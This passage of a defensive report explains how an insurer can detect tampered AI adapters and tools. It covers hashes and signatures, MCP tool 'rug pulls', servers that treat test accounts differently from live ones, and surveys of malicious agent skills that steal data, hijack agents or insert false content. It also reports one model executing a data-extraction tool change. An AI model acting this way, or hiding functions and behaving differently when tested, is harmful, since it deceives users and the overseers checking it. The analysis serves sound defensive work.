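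To tell tampering from a fault, the insurer needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose the policy server sends complete records to the insurer's test account and incomplete ones to its live account. If this is 100 times as likely under tampering as under a fault, the odds move from 50 to 1 against tampering to 2 to 1 in favour.

### What hashes and signatures prove

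If the adapter's hash matches the one recorded at approval, nobody has changed the file since, but it may already have been harmful when the insurer approved it. Pinning a version, which means refusing automatic updates, similarly helps assure the insurer which file the system runs, but has no effect on code that runs on a supplier's server.

A digital signature also indicates who supplied a file. The supplier signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a standard format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue.

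Google (2025) recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a public hub, when an operator chooses it for a product and when a developer uses it to train another model. Google's assurance holds only if nobody has compromised the developer's training systems. An adapter can carry a valid signature even if it was trained on bad data, an employee sabotaged it or an intruder signed it with a stolen key.

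*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, extends signing to records of how a developer made and changed a model. It leaves the recipient to decide whose claims to trust. Such records could help the insurer find out who made a harmful change to an adapter, and when.

Signatures on files do not cover answers from a hosted service. Sharif states in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. The draft proposes a way to do this but is not a standard.

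### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool server can present a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change the tool. Security writers call this a rug pull. According to *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, a post by the security vendor SecureW2, the standard tool list that an MCP server sends includes no hash or signed version number. So the operator has to save the approved definitions and compare later ones with them, which most MCP software does not do.

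Comparisons should cover the whole tool definition, not just the description. According to a project page on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the July 2026 revision of MCP includes fields that approval dialogs do not show. In 120 test calls to two vendors' models, most changes that a check of the description alone would miss had no effect on either model. But one change resembled an attempt to extract data, and Claude Opus 5 refused it all six times while GPT-5.6 Terra carried it out all six times.

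Most changes are ordinary maintenance. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests routine re-approval when a tool's description and version number both change, and urgent investigation when only the description changes. This is a reasonable way to sort alerts, but the version number is weak evidence of intent because honest developers forget to update it and an attacker can easily change it. The check would also miss the policy server starting to omit endorsements if its definition stayed the same.

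PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, another vendor's page, reports that its author had found no confirmed attack of this kind on a production system as of April 2026.

### Who is asking, and who benefits

A supplier that wants to pass tests and still harm customers must treat test requests differently from customer requests. The insurer can check for this by sending the same request from its test account and its live account at the same time, and repeating this several times. A consistent difference is suspicious, but it could also come from an outdated copy of the data on one machine or an update that has reached only some accounts, so the insurer should ask the supplier for its release records before drawing a conclusion.

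Errors that all go in the same direction are unlikely to be random, but they can still be accidental. If 20 wrong estimates are all too low, chance is a poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses all land the same way only about twice in a million attempts. A server that leaves out tax by mistake, however, would also make every estimate too low. Evidence of intent would be stronger if one contractor handled 2% of claims but appeared in 12 of 15 wrong decisions, all in its favour. The insurer could then rerun copies of those claims with only the contractor's name changed. If the decisions changed too, it should find out who gains from that contractor's business and who had access to the add-on.

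| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the one the insurer approved | Whether that file was harmful |
| Valid signature | Someone with the supplier's key signed this file | Quality, intent and theft of the key |
| Pinned version | Which file the system runs | Changes on a supplier's server |
| Changed tool description | The definition differs from the approved one | The reason, and any change in the server's code |
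| Different replies to different accounts | The server's replies depend on the account | Old data or an update in progress |
| Errors that favour one party | The harm has a pattern | A fault that happens to have the same effect |

Hidden functions are another useful sign that harm was deliberate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found that 115 of 157 malicious skills behaved in ways their documentation did not mention. One copied a legitimate 484-line skill for presentations and added three lines, which ran a script that secretly uploaded the user's files. A developer could add an upload function for an honest reason, but would then have little reason to hide it.

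### What surveys of malicious skills found

Surveys of public skills give some idea of how common tampering is and what attackers want. Liu, Chen and colleagues scanned two registries in January 2026, ran the flagged skills in isolated test systems, and reviewed those that behaved suspiciously. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used AI models to scan three marketplaces and reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined two marketplaces, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count for the ClawHub registry.

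| Survey | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | About 6,300 | 206, and 132 more suspicious | 3.3%, or 5.4% with the suspicious ones |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub in March 2026 | Over 800 | About 20% |

The shares differ by a factor of 200, partly because the surveys required different levels of proof. Individual campaigns also greatly affect the shares. Cisco attributed its 800 skills to one campaign, and a single actor made 85 of the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. None of the surveys measured the chance that a contracted supplier will tamper with an update, so none can replace the invented 0.1% in the Bayesian example.

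The attackers' aims were much more consistent. Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted them into stealing data, hijacking the agent and persistence (keeping access for later). Of the 82 disguised malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 35 stole passwords or other secrets and 34 installed malicious software. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills and classified 609 as delivering malware. Five redirected the agent's goals, and only one inserted biased or false content into its answers.

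### Whether quiet impairment is rare or uncounted

Judging by the last figure, attackers seldom try to make a model's answers worse. They have good reasons to prefer theft, since they can sell a stolen password at once, while only someone with a stake in a claim profits from a bad decision on it. Attacks through instructions are also less reliable than attacks through code. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, 94.5% of those with harmful code worked as intended, compared with 69.3% of those meant to insert false content through instructions.

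However, the surveys were poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues sent a skill for manual review only if it showed behaviour such as transmitting planted passwords, contacting an undocumented address, running disguised code or seeking extra privileges. A skill that merely told the assistant to apply the wrong excess would do none of these. Guo and colleagues started their collection from public reports of malicious skills, so it reflects what other people had already noticed.

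In tests of detection tools, two of the stronger scanners, from Tencent and Cisco, caught only 35.8% and 32.1% of the skills that inserted false content. A third, from Sentry, caught more than 91% of attacks of every type, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills.

Classification can hide such cases too. Etteib and colleagues describe a stock-analysis skill that sent all its requests through a proxy, a relay computer under the attacker's control. The attacker could read the requests and alter the market data that came back, though the researchers do not report any alteration. They recorded the skill under theft of secrets because they listed only one main aim for each skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill that redirected every request for a Claude model to another model through an attacker's proxy. That could have lowered the quality of every answer, but they did not measure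 its effect.

Quiet impairment is therefore probably less common than theft, but we can't tell from these surveys how much less. The insurer should check how much its conclusions depend on the rate of tampering it assumes. If it assumed a 1% chance of tampering per update instead of 0.1%, two alarms would raise that chance to about 16%.
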